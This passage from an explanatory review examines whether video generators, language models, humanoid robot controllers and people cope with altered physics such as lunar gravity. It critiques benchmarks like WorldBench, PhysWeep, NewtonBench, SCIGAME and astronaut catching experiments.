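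That explanation doesn't apply to the Cosmos models, which received several frames of the object already moving, enough to work out its acceleration. Cosmos 2 still averaged 4.3 m/s² for dropped objects and 13.2 for thrown ones, although both should accelerate downward at the same rate. Cosmos 2.5 averaged 10.5 for drops, which is close to correct, but only 4.8 for filmed drops. A mean near 9.81 in one set of scenes is therefore weak evidence that a generator has learned Earth's gravity.

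WorldBench also measures viscosity and friction. It estimates viscosity from how fast a steel ball sinks through a liquid. Honey is about twelve times as viscous as glycerine, but it came out more viscous in only 52% of comparisons between Cosmos 2.5 videos, barely better than chance. Upadhyay and colleagues find that models tend to make unusual materials behave more like average ones.

Friction seemed to go better. Several models, including Cosmos 2.5 and Hunyuan, gave rubber a higher friction than plastic in every comparison. But the test may flatter them. The researchers calculate the friction coefficient μ from the acceleration a of a steel block on a ramp at angle θ:

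μ = (g sin θ − a) / (g cos θ)

If a generator makes the block barely accelerate, a is close to zero and the formula gives about tan θ, whatever the surface. A block at rest needs a steeper slope to start sliding on rubber than on plastic, which suggests that the rubber ramps were steeper. If so, a model that made every block creep downhill could rank the two materials correctly without responding to the material.

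### Changing one detail in the prompt

Another approach is to change the physics in the prompt and compare the two videos. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, May 2026) did this with 319 pairs of prompts and nine generators. The prompts in each pair shared a photograph, taken from footage of driving or robot arms, and differed in one physical detail, such as whether a car accelerates gently or hard. They did not mention the consequences. An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the videos and agreed with human labels 82% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with each other (84%).

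The best overall score for pairs was 51.7%, from Grok Imagine, with Veo 3.1 next at 50.9%. The four open models averaged about 28%. This score includes credit for keeping the background the same. The share of pairs that ended differently in the correct way was lower, at 45.1% for Grok Imagine. Across all nine generators, it depended strongly on what changed:

| What changed | Correct difference in outcome |
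|---|---|
| Force or degree of an action | 40.4% |
| Position of an action | 30.9% |
| Material or medium | 23.9% |
| Obstacles | 15.5% |
| Timing | 15.3% |
| Surface friction | 14.2% |

Changes in an object's mass, a smaller category in the benchmark, were harder still, at 7.4%. Cai and colleagues suggest that the generators respond more to visible differences than to hidden physical properties. Friction is no harder to simulate than force, but hard acceleration is a familiar sight, while a light cup and a heavy block can look identical in the first frame. The benchmark doesn't vary gravity, but a picture of a ball in mid-air doesn't show how strong gravity is either.

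The shared photograph may make friction harder to generate correctly. If it shows a dry road, a prompt asking for an icy one contradicts the photograph, and a generator that follows the photograph will produce the wrong outcome.

Cai and colleagues stress that two convincing videos can fail as a pair. HunyuanVideo 1.5, for example, scored 64.4% for physics on single videos and 12.2% on pairs. But among the 314 pairs in which both videos passed every individual check, only 8.3% had the wrong outcome. Most of the wrong outcomes therefore occurred in pairs where at least one video had a detectable fault, such as not showing the requested action.

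Interactive world models, which generate video in response to a user's controls, have similar trouble with consequences. *WMEVAL* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) compared six of them with matching simulations. In one scene, a rolling ball should set off a chain of falling dominoes. An AI judge found the complete chain of events in only 3 of 15 videos from Google's Project Genie.

### Asking for the Moon

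*PhysWeep*, published in September 2026, is the most direct test so far. It gives a generator the first frame of a moving disc and a prompt that names the conditions, such as the Moon or Jupiter, then measures the gravity in the resulting video. The requested gravity ranges from 1.6 to 25 m/s². It tests three open models, LTX-Video, CogVideoX-5B and DynamiCrafter, which were no longer the latest at the time.

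If a generator followed the request, gravity in its videos would increase by 1 m/s² for every extra 1 m/s² requested. For requests between 5 and 15 m/s², the measured change per extra 1 m/s² requested was −0.015 m/s² for LTX-Video, 0.070 for CogVideoX and −0.025 for DynamiCrafter. Measurement error doesn't explain the failure, because the same software measured a change of 1.0001 in videos from a simulator. The estimates for the generators are less precise, but they rule out a correct response in all three. DynamiCrafter's true response could still be almost half as strong as it should be.

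In CogVideoX's videos, gravity depended far more on the random seed than on the requested value. One seed gave about 11.4 m/s² whether the requested value was 5 or 15, and another gave about 7.1. Their average, 9.3, is close to Earth's gravity, but neither seed produced that value. LTX-Video mostly left the disc near its starting position, even when the prompt asked for extremely strong gravity.

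These results may partly reflect the unusual scenes, since plain discs on simple backgrounds are unlike most training footage. The software could fit the motion in only 20% of LTX-Video's clips in the 5 to 15 range, compared with 80% for CogVideoX. In a further test, DynamiCrafter received the first and middle frames, which showed how far the disc should fall, but its measurable clips still showed almost no gravity.

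Training on several gravities appears to help. In work published in June 2026, Hu and colleagues, who replayed the same game actions at different gravities, tested Wan 2.2 before and after training on clips labelled with their gravity. They requested 0.25, 0.75 and 10 times Earth's gravity. Before training, all three accelerations were close to zero, and the one for 10 times Earth's gravity was lower than the one for 0.75 times. After training, all three were in the right order.

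Unlike the adapter trained on 100 Earth drops, this model could learn the effect of gravity from examples at different strengths. Its listed training values were 0.05, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 20 times Earth's gravity. The three test values were not in that list but fell within its range, as would the Moon's gravity, at about 0.17 times Earth's. The measured comparison therefore tests whether the model can interpolate between training values, not extrapolate beyond them, and it covers only one scene and action sequence.

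## Do language models reason correctly about worlds with different physics?

A language model can answer the Moon question in numbers instead of pictures. To calculate how far the standard throw goes on the Moon, it only has to put the strength of lunar gravity into the range formula, and textbooks print both. Lunar gravity is new to a model trained only on Earth throws, but not to a language model whose training text already describes it.

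An answer of 61.7 metres still shows that the model can combine a formula with the right constant, but it doesn't show whether the model could work out anything its training text hadn't already stated. More generally, when a model does well on real physics, testers can't tell whether it reasoned or reproduced a memorized conclusion, as Zhang (2026) points out in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*.

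Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, measured this kind of recall. They gave 14 language models a description of a formula's inputs and output, without any data, and had each model write the formula five times. They counted the formula as memorized if at least three attempts had the right form. All 14 models had memorized 11 of the 118 formulas from research papers, including one for the strength of gravity at different latitudes on Earth. Another 46 had not been memorized by any model. Claude Opus 5.5 had memorized the most, at 44.1%. Recall was considerably higher for textbook formulas, and the range formula is one of those.

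Testers have tried to keep models from answering from memory by changing the numbers in a problem, giving a familiar quantity an invented value, or replacing the physical law.

### New numbers, same law

*ABench-Physics* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 physics problems whose numbers a program can change without changing the solution method. Across 15 models, the average score was 22.5 percentage points lower on the changed problems than on the originals. The score of OpenAI's o3, for example, fell from 79% to 51%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models often rely on superficial pattern matching.

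However, the scoring rule alone could produce a drop of this size. A model got credit for a changed problem only if it solved every version, and the released set has three versions of each. Suppose a model has memorized nothing and solves any one version 75% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will solve all three only 42% of the time, a drop of 33 points. The scoring rule's actual effect is probably smaller, because a hard problem tends to be hard in every version, but the experiment can't separate that effect from memorization. The models are also from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

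Changing a problem can also make it harder. *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI*, a 2026 study, compared students and language models on sets of problems meant to be equivalent. In one set, the models did unusually badly on six versions, and students scored lowest on three of those six. In one problem, it was unclear whether a height of 15 metres was measured from the ground or from the top of a compressed mat.

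A better design compares the effect of changing a problem's numbers with the effect of rewording it. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tests 16 model configurations this way, using 346 problems with changed numbers and, as a control, 436 reworded problems with the same numbers. If changing the numbers lowers the score more than rewording does, it becomes more plausible that the model had memorized answers. A program recalculates every answer and rejects a changed-number problem if its answer is the same as the original's. The physical constants stay fixed, though, so this is not a parameter shift.

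Numbers irrelevant to the physical law can also change the probability a model assigns to the correct answer. In one example from *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a 2-kilogram object moves at 3 metres per second around a circle with a radius of 1 metre. The force needed to keep it there is mv²/r, or 18 newtons. The question also mentions the temperature of the track wall, which doesn't affect the force. When that temperature was 18 °C, the same number as the correct force, the probability that the language model Qwen assigned to the correct answer fell by a factor of about ten. But Qwen answered 6 newtons at every temperature, so the temperature never turned a right answer into a wrong one.

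### A familiar quantity with an invented value

*QuantiPhy* (2025) comes closer to the Moon test. It gives models a video and one physical quantity in real units, and they have to estimate another. In 161 cases, the researchers multiplied the given quantity by a factor between 0.001 and 700 and left the video and the question unchanged. The correct answer changes by the same factor, but the models' estimates stayed close to realistic values. Their response gain would therefore be close to 0. Scores fell by 80% for most models and by 70% for the best one.

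Unfamiliar physics is unlikely to explain this failure, because the law stayed the same and the prompt stated the new value. But that value was 700 times too large for the ordinary scene in the video, and a person might assume it was a typing error. A written question about an invented planet with a gravity of 6.4 m/s² avoids this conflict, but it is also much easier because the model can just put 6.4 into the formula.

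### Replacing the law

When the law itself changes, memorized answers from real physics are wrong. In July 2026, Zhang tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in three such worlds:

- **F = mv:** A push sets an object's speed instead of its acceleration. The object moves at full speed as soon as the push begins and stops when it ends.
- **Aristotelian mechanics:** Heavier bodies fall faster, smoke rises and stones fall because each seeks its natural place, and a vacuum is impossible.
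- **Decay World:** Every measurable quantity loses 1% of its value per second, without friction or any other cause.

The prompts never stated these rules. A model received 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and had to infer the rules, restate them precisely and use them to predict new situations. It then reviewed its own work. Each step ran in a new session that received only the text of earlier answers. Each model had five trials per world.

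To pass a trial, a model had to get the rules, the restatement and all the predictions right. In the F = mv and Aristotelian worlds, its list of rules also had to be well organized. The last column of the table counts the trials in which all the predictions were right, regardless of the other steps.

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | All passes | All predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
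| F = mv | 3/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 6/15 | 14/15 |
| Aristotelian | 2/5 | 4/5 | 0/5 | 6/15 | 9/15 |
| Decay World | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/15 | 1/15 |

In the F = mv world, the pass rate of 6/15 is a poor measure of the models' ability to predict. GPT-5.5 had the right rules and predictions in all five trials, but failed three of them because its list of rules was repetitive or poorly organized. Zhang reports that Gemini reverted to F = ma in four trials when it inferred the rules. But its predictions were right in three of those four, which would be surprising if it had used F = ma to make them.

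The ban on modern vocabulary was also strict. Each world had a list of forbidden terms, and a model broke the rule even if it named a forbidden idea only to reject it. In one Aristotelian trial, Claude wrote that it would not import the standard answer that a feather falls like an iron ball. Zhang counts this as a leak of modern physics, but a model that can name the modern answer and set it aside is doing much of what the task requires. Claude made a clearer error when it predicted how a feather would fall in an evacuated chamber, which cannot exist in Aristotle's physics.

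Decay World produced a different kind of error. Of 60 numerical predictions, 37 were right and the other 23 had the right direction but the wrong ratio. Getting the direction right is not very impressive here, because all the observations in this world show things declining. In the F = mv world, none of the 45 predictions had the right direction but the wrong ratio.

Most of the wrong ratios came from treating energy as the quantity that decays. In one observation, a weight on a spring swings 10 centimetres at first and 3.7 centimetres after 100 seconds. This matches a loss of 1% per second, since 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times is about 0.37. In standard physics, the energy of a spring is proportional to the square of its swing. If the energy lost 1% per second, the swing would lose only about 0.5% per second and would measure about 6 centimetres after 100 seconds.

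Decay World's rule may have contributed to these errors, because it can't hold for every measurable quantity at once. For example, the height a pendulum reaches grows roughly with the square of the width of its swing, so if the width shrinks by 1% per second, the height has to shrink by about 2% per second. Applying the rule consistently therefore requires choosing which quantity it applies to, and standard physics suggests energy.

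The score of 0/15 also exaggerates the failure. Each trial had four numerical predictions, and a model with an independent 62% chance of getting each one right would get all four right in only about one trial in seven.

A Claude model and a GPT model judged the answers, and a human settled their disagreements. In the first audited round for each world, the human agreed with the GPT judge in 14 of 17 disputes about the Aristotelian answers but only 2 of 12 about F = mv. In Decay World, the GPT judge cited forbidden words that were not in the answer or not on the list. The human reviewed only the disputes, so an error that both judges made would have stayed in the results.

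### Finding the law by experiment

In other tests, the model chooses its own experiments. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, created 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics by altering familiar laws. In one example, the force of gravity falls with the distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2:

F = G′ m₁m₂ / r^1.5

In *NewtonBench*, the model chooses two masses and a distance, receives the force, and repeats this until it is ready to submit a formula. According to a published summary, GPT-5 did best in the original tests, recovering 75.9% of the laws overall but only 40.3% when the law was part of a complex system.

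As with air drag, the new exponent can count as a change to the law or only to a parameter. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) treat it as a parameter change and build a test with stranger physics. Their 22 simulated worlds include forces that change over time, invisible particles and extra dimensions. A model places particles, observes their noisy paths, then submits a program that predicts the motion and a written explanation.

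Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of these worlds on a single attempt and 50% at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7% on a single attempt and 36.4% at least once in five, although its predictions were more accurate on average. To pass, a model needed a prediction error below 10% and a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 for its explanation, as graded by Claude Opus 4.6. Wiemann and colleagues call these thresholds somewhat arbitrary. They also acknowledge that a Claude judge may favour Claude, though it rated GPT-5.5's explanations higher than Opus 4.7's when the models had fewer rounds of experiments.

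In November 2026, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, ran both tests on newer but mostly smaller models. They compared a simple loop of reasoning and experiments with a system that makes the model keep a record of its hypotheses and the evidence for and against each one. The table shows the share of laws recovered in NewtonBench and the share of worlds passed within three attempts in DiscoverPhysics:

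| Model | NewtonBench, simple loop | NewtonBench, with record | DiscoverPhysics, simple loop | DiscoverPhysics, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 60.9% | 0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7% | 53.0% | 18.2% | 36.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 72.1% | 0% | 9.1% |

The DiscoverPhysics percentages are consistent with a test on the 11 public worlds, which would mean Gemini 3.7 Flash went from two worlds to four. The NewtonBench gains come from many more tasks. The record gives the models no new knowledge of physics, so part of their original failure came from how they investigated. In the NewtonBench runs that Yu and colleagues analysed, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite kept a hypothesis despite recognizing evidence against it in 15.7% of runs with the simple loop and 9.5% of runs with the record.

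In all of these tests, the model is told that there is a law to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model notices an altered law without being told that there is one. The model explores a simulated room with balls and boxes. In one room, two balls rise when they are close together. GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law in 16.7% of its runs, and 11 other models never did. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra that the laws might be different and gave it a clue, it succeeded in 28.6% of its runs.

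A discovery counted only if it was correct and supported by recorded experiments. Claude Opus 5 identified the altered law in 16.7% of its runs, but its final score was zero because the judge, another language model, did not accept the evidence in any of its reports.

### Original and altered laws side by side

A low score on altered laws means little without a score on the original laws from the same test. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *SCIGAME*, provide both. They took 20 classical relations and 24 from papers published between April and September 2026, and made an altered version of each. In one task, the model sees the original and altered formulas and has to determine which one fits the data. In the other, it has to find the formula itself. The table shows success rates for the classical relations when the model receives four observations:

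| Model | Choose, original | Choose, altered | Find, original | Find, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.7% | 88.3% | 66.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 63.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 91.7% | 48.3% | 53.3% | 0% |

All nine models scored zero at finding the altered classical formulas, and the best score rose to only 1.7% when they chose their own experiments. For the recent relations, GPT-6 Astra found 9.7% of the altered formulas from four observations and 16.7% when it chose its own experiments.

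These scores require the exact formula. GPT-6 Astra found only 66.7% of the original classical formulas, but its predictions for them scored 0.999 out of 1, so the strict rule excluded many formulas that fit the data almost perfectly. Under a more lenient rule, which accepts any formula whose predictions fall within a set tolerance, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 65.3% of the altered recent relations when it had eight observations.

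The strict rule is useful because strong models, as Zhao and colleagues note, tend to fit a polynomial to the data instead of looking for a physically motivated formula. A polynomial can be accurate throughout the tested range and badly wrong beyond it, as the tangent rule was on the Moon.

### A strong habit or a missing law?

A model that fails in an F = mv world may still answer every question about the Moon correctly, because those questions only change a constant in a law the model knows. The F = mv world requires the model to set aside a law it knows, and someone who has never studied physics has less to set aside. Only a model that knows how a spring's energy relates to its swing can produce the wrong ratios seen in Decay World.

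Zhao and colleagues conclude that familiar laws hinder models when the real relation is different. This is plausible for DeepSeek-V4 Flash, which chose the right formula much less often when that formula was the altered one. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 did not favor the familiar formula. They accepted an unfamiliar law when it was presented next to the familiar one, so their difficulty was in proposing it.

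The gap between models' scores for finding original and altered formulas is weaker evidence of interference from prior knowledge. Four observations may be enough to confirm a formula the model already knows but far too few to determine an unknown one, so prior knowledge could raise the score on the original laws without lowering the score on the altered ones.

Huang and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They altered published formulas, mostly by adding terms, and let the models query a simulator. On average, the models fully recovered 12% to 13% of the altered laws, whether all the models had memorized the original or none had. If memory interfered, they should have done worst on altered versions of the formulas they knew best. Memory helped only with the part of the formula that had not changed. GPT-6 fully recovered 42% of the altered laws. However, the added terms were physically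 plausible, so a model could accept them without giving up anything it knew, which it could not do with F = mv.

A direct test would keep the altered law and the data the same and vary only how much the model can recognize. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) is a set of physics problems that controls how much prior knowledge the model receives. If a model found an altered law of gravity more often when the prompt called the inputs a, b and c instead of masses and distance, its memory of Newton's law would have been interfering. If it did equally poorly with both sets of names, the model would be failing at searching for the law.

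## Do robots and people adapted to Earth cope with other gravity?

A language model answers the Moon question with a number. Robots and people can be tested through movement instead, because a robot's steps and a person's timing when catching a ball have to suit the local gravity. These movements can reveal habits tuned to Earth, although strength, balance and reaction time also affect the result.

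In *Do Earth-Trained Humanoid Controllers Walk on the Moon?*, Casadesus Vila, Deevi and Gao (2026) of Stanford University tested controllers for a simulated Unitree G1, a 33.3-kilogram humanoid robot with 29 motorized joints. They trained the controllers by reinforcement learning, rewarding a network for moving at the requested speed without falling. Some controllers trained only in Earth's gravity, some only in the Moon's, and some across the full range between the two. Two others trained in Earth's gravity first and then in the Moon's. The ground was flat or rough, and some controllers did half of their training on simulated soil.

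In each test, the robot stands for 2 seconds and then follows a walking command for 8 seconds. It counts as fallen if its pelvis drops below 20 centimetres or its body tilts by more than 46 degrees. The table gives the percentage of tests without a fall, averaged over three training runs per controller. The uneven ground is rigid, with craters, rocks and undulations. The soil is flat and consists of sand on Earth and a model of lunar soil on the Moon.

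| Training | Earth, flat | Earth, uneven | Earth, sand | Moon, flat | Moon, uneven | Moon, soil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, flat | 100 | 53 | 96 | 64 | 45 | 92 |
| Earth, rough | 100 | 98 | 33 | 74 | 43 | 96 |
| Earth, rough and soil | 100 | 98 | 99 | 75 | 54 | 84 |
| Moon, flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Moon, rough and soil | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 97 | 100 |
| Earth then Moon, rough and soil | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
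| Whole range, flat | 92 | 29 | 0 | 100 | 53 | 100 |
| Whole range, rough | 99 | 96 | 13 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Whole range, rough and soil | 99 | 95 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 100 |

### From Earth to the Moon and back

Flat, rigid ground on the Moon is a clean parameter shift for the Earth-trained controllers, and they kept the robots upright in 64% to 75% of tests. But robots were still falling over when the tests ended. Of those with the flat-trained controller that were upright after 8 seconds, 15% fell in the last 2 seconds. If they kept falling at that rate, only about 13% of all the robots with that controller would be upright after 30 seconds.

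Staying upright is also easier than walking well. The Earth-trained controllers used roughly 5 to 19 times as much energy per metre on the Moon as controllers trained in lunar gravity. On uneven lunar ground, the controller trained on rough Earth terrain barely moved forward, and in one of its three training runs it drifted slightly backwards. Training on rough terrain had raised its success rate on uneven ground on Earth from 53% to 98% but made no consistent difference on the Moon.

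The exact percentages also depend on the simulator. When Casadesus Vila and colleagues repeated the flat lunar test in a second simulator, half of the Earth-trained networks did noticeably better, staying upright in 81% to 92% of tests.

In the opposite direction, the six controllers that had trained only on the Moon, or finished their training there, fell in every test on Earth. On flat rigid ground, all but one of their 4,608 falls came before the robot had received the command to walk.

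The robot weighs about 54 newtons on the Moon and 327 on Earth. The Moon-trained controllers had learned to stand in a crouch, which takes little effort under lunar gravity. On Earth, five of the six pushed the ankles to the end of their range in at least two-thirds of tests, usually within a second, and the ankle motors sometimes reached their maximum torque. The knee motors had torque to spare. Casadesus Vila and colleagues conclude that the falls are consistent with overloaded ankles, but they did not test this by giving the robot stronger ankles. The sixth controller slumped forward without reaching any joint's limits, so overloaded ankles can't explain every fall.

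Weaker gravity doesn't overload the joints in this way. A body the height of the robot's legs also tips over about 2.5 times as slowly on the Moon, which gives the robot more time and makes a 10-second test less demanding. The asymmetry is therefore weak evidence of which controllers had learned more physics, since a controller could respond correctly to gravity and still fall because the robot's ankles are too weak for its posture.

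Weaker gravity is not always easier, however. Casadesus Vila and colleagues also tested SONIC, a published controller trained on about 700 hours of recorded human movement. It never fell on flat ground on Earth but stayed upright in only 10% of tests on the Moon. SONIC plans its movements without any information about gravity, so it times its steps as it would on Earth.

### Training across the range

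The simplest remedy was to vary gravity during training. Casadesus Vila and colleagues drew a new value for each episode between 1.62 and 9.81 m/s², favouring low values so that about half fell below 4 m/s². Training this way, with rough terrain and soil added, produced the only controller that did well everywhere. In all the conditions in the table and on 20-degree slopes, it stayed upright in at least 84% of tests on Earth and 96% on the Moon.

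An Earth-trained controller that was trained further for the Moon performed equally well there, but it needed 50% more training and could no longer walk on Earth. Losing that ability matters in practice because engineers would want to test a lunar robot on Earth before launching it.

Semigroup-JEPA received the strength of gravity as a number, but these controllers sense only its direction. If they use its strength at all, they have to infer it from the last ten readings of the robot's joints and movements, which cover about a fifth of a second. Those readings contain some evidence of it, because the same effort from the leg motors pushes the body up faster when gravity is weak. But the experiment doesn't show that the controllers make this inference, because a way of walking that works in any gravity in the range would also pass. Giving a controller on Earth a record of movements from the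 Moon would help to separate the two explanations. Gu and Yan did a similar test with records from a different robot arm.

Earth and the Moon are the two ends of the training range, so the success is not extrapolation either. Testing whether these controllers can cope with unfamiliar gravity would require gravity outside that range, such as Pluto's or Jupiter's. The results show that one network can handle a sixfold range of gravity after being trained across it, while other humanoid training has varied gravity by as little as 0.1 m/s².

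### Why soil makes the lunar results uncertain

On rigid ground, changing gravity changes the robot's weight. On soil, it may also change the strength of the ground, because gravity presses the grains together. A standing robot sinks as deep on the Moon as on Earth if the soil's strength falls in proportion to gravity, but much less if the strength stays the same.

Experiments have given different results for how much gravity affects the ground's resistance to movement. Casadesus Vila and colleagues cite a study in which the resistance to moving through wet beds of small spheres was proportional to gravity. In another, the force needed to push a cone into imitation lunar soil was only 9% to 29% lower at a sixth of Earth's gravity. The full effect of changing gravity in a simulated lunar test is therefore unknown.

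In the soil model used for training, strength is proportional to gravity. The researchers adjusted the lunar version until the robot's footprints, made using one of the controllers they were testing, matched the depth expected from Apollo bootprints. The controller trained on flat, rigid Earth ground stayed upright on the Moon in 92% of tests on soil and only 64% on rigid ground, even though it had never encountered soil. This benefit could come from the soil model, so it isn't good evidence that lunar soil steadies a robot.

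Casadesus Vila and colleagues therefore accept a lunar soil effect only when two other soil models agree on it. Soil strength depends partly on gravity in one of these models and not at all in the other. They found no clear loss of progress on soil for the Moon-trained controllers. But they ran at most six tests per condition with the slower model, and the results don't rule out losses of about 30% in some cases. The G1 is also light for the size of its feet. A robot of 70 kilograms or more with similar feet would sink deeper, and training on soil would probably matter more for it.

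### Catching a ball in orbit

People have had far more practice in Earth's gravity than any robot, and an orbiting spacecraft is a good place to test what they have learned from it. Gravity in orbit is nearly as strong as on the ground, but the spacecraft and everything in it fall together. A ball pushed towards an astronaut's hand therefore moves at a constant speed, as if g were zero.

*Does the Brain Model Newton's Laws?* (Faint, 2001) describes a catching experiment on the Neurolab space shuttle mission. A 400-gram ball started 1.6 metres above the astronaut's outstretched hand and moved down at 0.7, 1.7 or 2.7 metres per second. On Earth the astronauts began to rotate the forearm about 0.2 seconds before contact. In orbit they prepared too early. Their biceps activity peaked longer before impact than on Earth, as it would if they expected the ball to speed up.

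A short calculation shows how large the error could be. Suppose a catcher sees the ball's distance d and speed v correctly, assumes Earth's gravity, and starts to move when the ball seems to be 0.2 seconds away. The movement then begins when

d = v · 0.2 + ½ · 9.81 · 0.2²

The second term adds about 20 centimetres to the distance, whatever the ball's speed. In orbit the ball takes d/v seconds to cover this distance, so a slow ball produces the largest error:

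| Starting speed | Flight time on Earth | Flight time in orbit | Movement starts before contact in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m/s | 0.50 s | 2.29 s | 0.48 s |
| 1.7 m/s | 0.42 s | 0.94 s | 0.32 s |
| 2.7 m/s | 0.36 s | 0.59 s | 0.27 s |

These are predictions from a simple rule, not measurements, and real catchers can correct themselves mid-movement. *Gravity as a Strong Prior* (Jörges and López-Moliner, 2017), a review of research on gravity and perception, describes how the astronauts did this. They started to rotate the forearm early, reversed the movement, and caught the ball with the forearm less rotated than on Earth. The task was set up so that every catch succeeded, so counting catches would not have revealed the error.

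The astronauts repeated the test on days 3, 9 and 15 of the mission. Their movements became smoother and the premature movement shrank, but they still started too early on day 15. They had no specific training in catching during those two weeks of weightlessness, so the result shows that adaptation is slow under those conditions, not that it is impossible. According to Faint, the experimenters suspected that the laboratory itself slowed adaptation. Spacelab had a recognizable floor and ceiling, and astronauts usually stayed "upright", which gave them a strong sense of up and down.

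*Visual gravitational motion and the vestibular system in humans* points out that people can judge constant speed reliably and are good at timing horizontal targets that move at constant speed. They make errors when such a target descends, which suggests that the errors come from expecting descending objects to accelerate rather than from poor perception of motion.

### Earth's gravity as a strong expectation

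Psychologists call this expectation an *internal model of gravity*, and they can test it at several gravities in experiments on the ground. In one study that Jörges and López-Moliner describe, people watched a ball on a partly hidden curved path and judged when it would arrive. Their estimates were too early at zero gravity, correct at Earth's gravity and too late at twice Earth's gravity. A fixed expectation of 9.81 m/s² would produce the same pattern.

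Jörges and López-Moliner explain the expectation with Bayes' rule, which combines what someone already believes with new evidence and gives more weight to whichever is more precise. For bell-shaped uncertainties, the best estimate of gravity is

g_est = (g₀ / σ₀² + s / σ_s²) / (1 / σ₀² + 1 / σ_s²)

Here g₀ is the expected gravity, s is the value sensed, and σ₀ and σ_s are their uncertainties. People are poor at seeing acceleration, so σ_s is large, while a lifetime on Earth makes σ₀ small. For example, if σ₀ is 1 m/s² and σ_s is 3 m/s², someone who senses zero gravity would still estimate 8.8 m/s². On Earth, the expectation helps by correcting for imprecise vision, but it causes errors when gravity changes, as does the 0.102 in the fitted formula for thrown balls.

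Practice can reduce the errors without changing the gravity people expect. In another experiment covered by the review, participants punched a ball that fell behind a screen while the screen showed it descending at constant speed. Their timing improved within five or six attempts, then stopped improving while it was still less accurate than at Earth's gravity. If they had lowered their estimate of gravity, their timing for balls that accelerated normally should have got worse, but it did not.

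The experimenters suggest that participants waited longer before moving, so they didn't have to predict as far ahead. If a person expects gravity g but the target moves at constant speed, the predicted position is off by ½gt², where t is how far ahead the person predicts. At 0.2 seconds the error is 20 centimetres, but at 0.123 seconds, close to the minimum human reaction time in this kind of task, it is only 7 centimetres. Waiting would therefore reduce errors on constant-speed targets even though the person still expected 9.81 m/s².

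Critics objected that the real ball behind the screen moved differently from the image. At the slowest speed, participants had a window of 24 milliseconds to hit the real ball, while the image implied a window of 214 milliseconds. This mismatch may explain part of the plateau. But at the highest speed the two windows were almost the same, and participants still punched too early.

The brain seems to combine its long experience of Earth's gravity with signals from the balance organs in the inner ear. People tested during short spells of weightlessness, on aeroplanes flying along an arc, made the opposite error and expected descending targets to slow down. Jörges and López-Moliner think this probably happened because each spell follows a period of extra-strong gravity. When that suddenly stops, the balance organs signal an upward pull.

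According to *Gravity and Known Size Calibrate Visual Information to Time Parabolic Trajectories*, people in virtual reality can adapt to unfamiliar gravities within a few attempts, but they remain less accurate than they are under Earth's gravity.

### Holding on too tightly

Opsomer, Vandergooten and colleagues, in *Effect of Risks, Consequences, and Gravitational Priors on Sensorimotor Coordination*, measured how tightly people grip an object while moving it during a much longer stay in space. On Earth, the fingers have to support the object's weight as well as control its motion. Technology Networks' *Astronauts Still Think Gravity Exists in Space* reports that 11 astronauts on the International Space Station rhythmically moved objects of 400 to 800 grams and, even after months, gripped them harder than necessary.

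The researchers think the astronauts treated the objects as if they had negative weight and might float upwards. The timing of the grip is more informative than its strength, because someone who still expected normal weight would also squeeze too hard. When a person moves an object up and down on Earth, the load on the fingers is greatest at the bottom of the movement. With negative weight it would be greatest at the top, and with no weight it would be the same at both ends.

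Gripping harder may also be sensible. Scientific American quotes a scientist who calls it a larger safety margin against slips, since a drifting object can still do damage. If so, the tight grip reflects the harm a slip could do as well as an expectation about gravity. The astronauts' coordination was off for a while after they returned to Earth, but it recovered quickly.

### Reasoning about half and double gravity

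*Real-Time Embodied Experience Shapes High-Level Reasoning Under Altered Gravity* (Grandchamp des Raux, Ghilardi and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that the journal eLife published with its reviews, tested people with puzzles, which allow time for deliberate thought that catching and gripping do not. Participants chose one of three tools and placed it in a two-dimensional scene so that a red ball would end up in a green area. In one study, 44 people played at Earth's gravity. In another, 40 people played at half or double gravity, with the value written above the game.

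To test whether reasoning about gravity depends on feeling it at that moment, the researchers disturbed participants' sense of balance during the games with a weak electric current behind the ears. In a control condition, the current went through the neck and produced the same feeling on the skin.

According to the abstract, people failed more often with the disturbance at Earth's gravity, and the effect was smaller at altered gravity. The evidence for both claims is weak. Averaged over all the games, the disturbance had no significant effect on performance in either study. At altered gravity, the success rate was 67.3% with the disturbance and 66.7% without it. The first claim depends on differences in single games. One reviewer counted 70 comparisons in the study at Earth's gravity and found that 7 were significant, while chance alone would produce about 3 or 4. The second claim depends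 on an index that the researchers had not planned in advance, and only one of its five versions was significant (p = 0.046).

The success rate of about two-thirds at altered gravity is more relevant to the Moon test but hard to interpret. Players had up to eight attempts at each puzzle and saw the result each time, so they could find a solution by trial and error without predicting the motion correctly. Comparing first-attempt success on the same puzzles at normal and altered gravity would be much closer to a Moon test.

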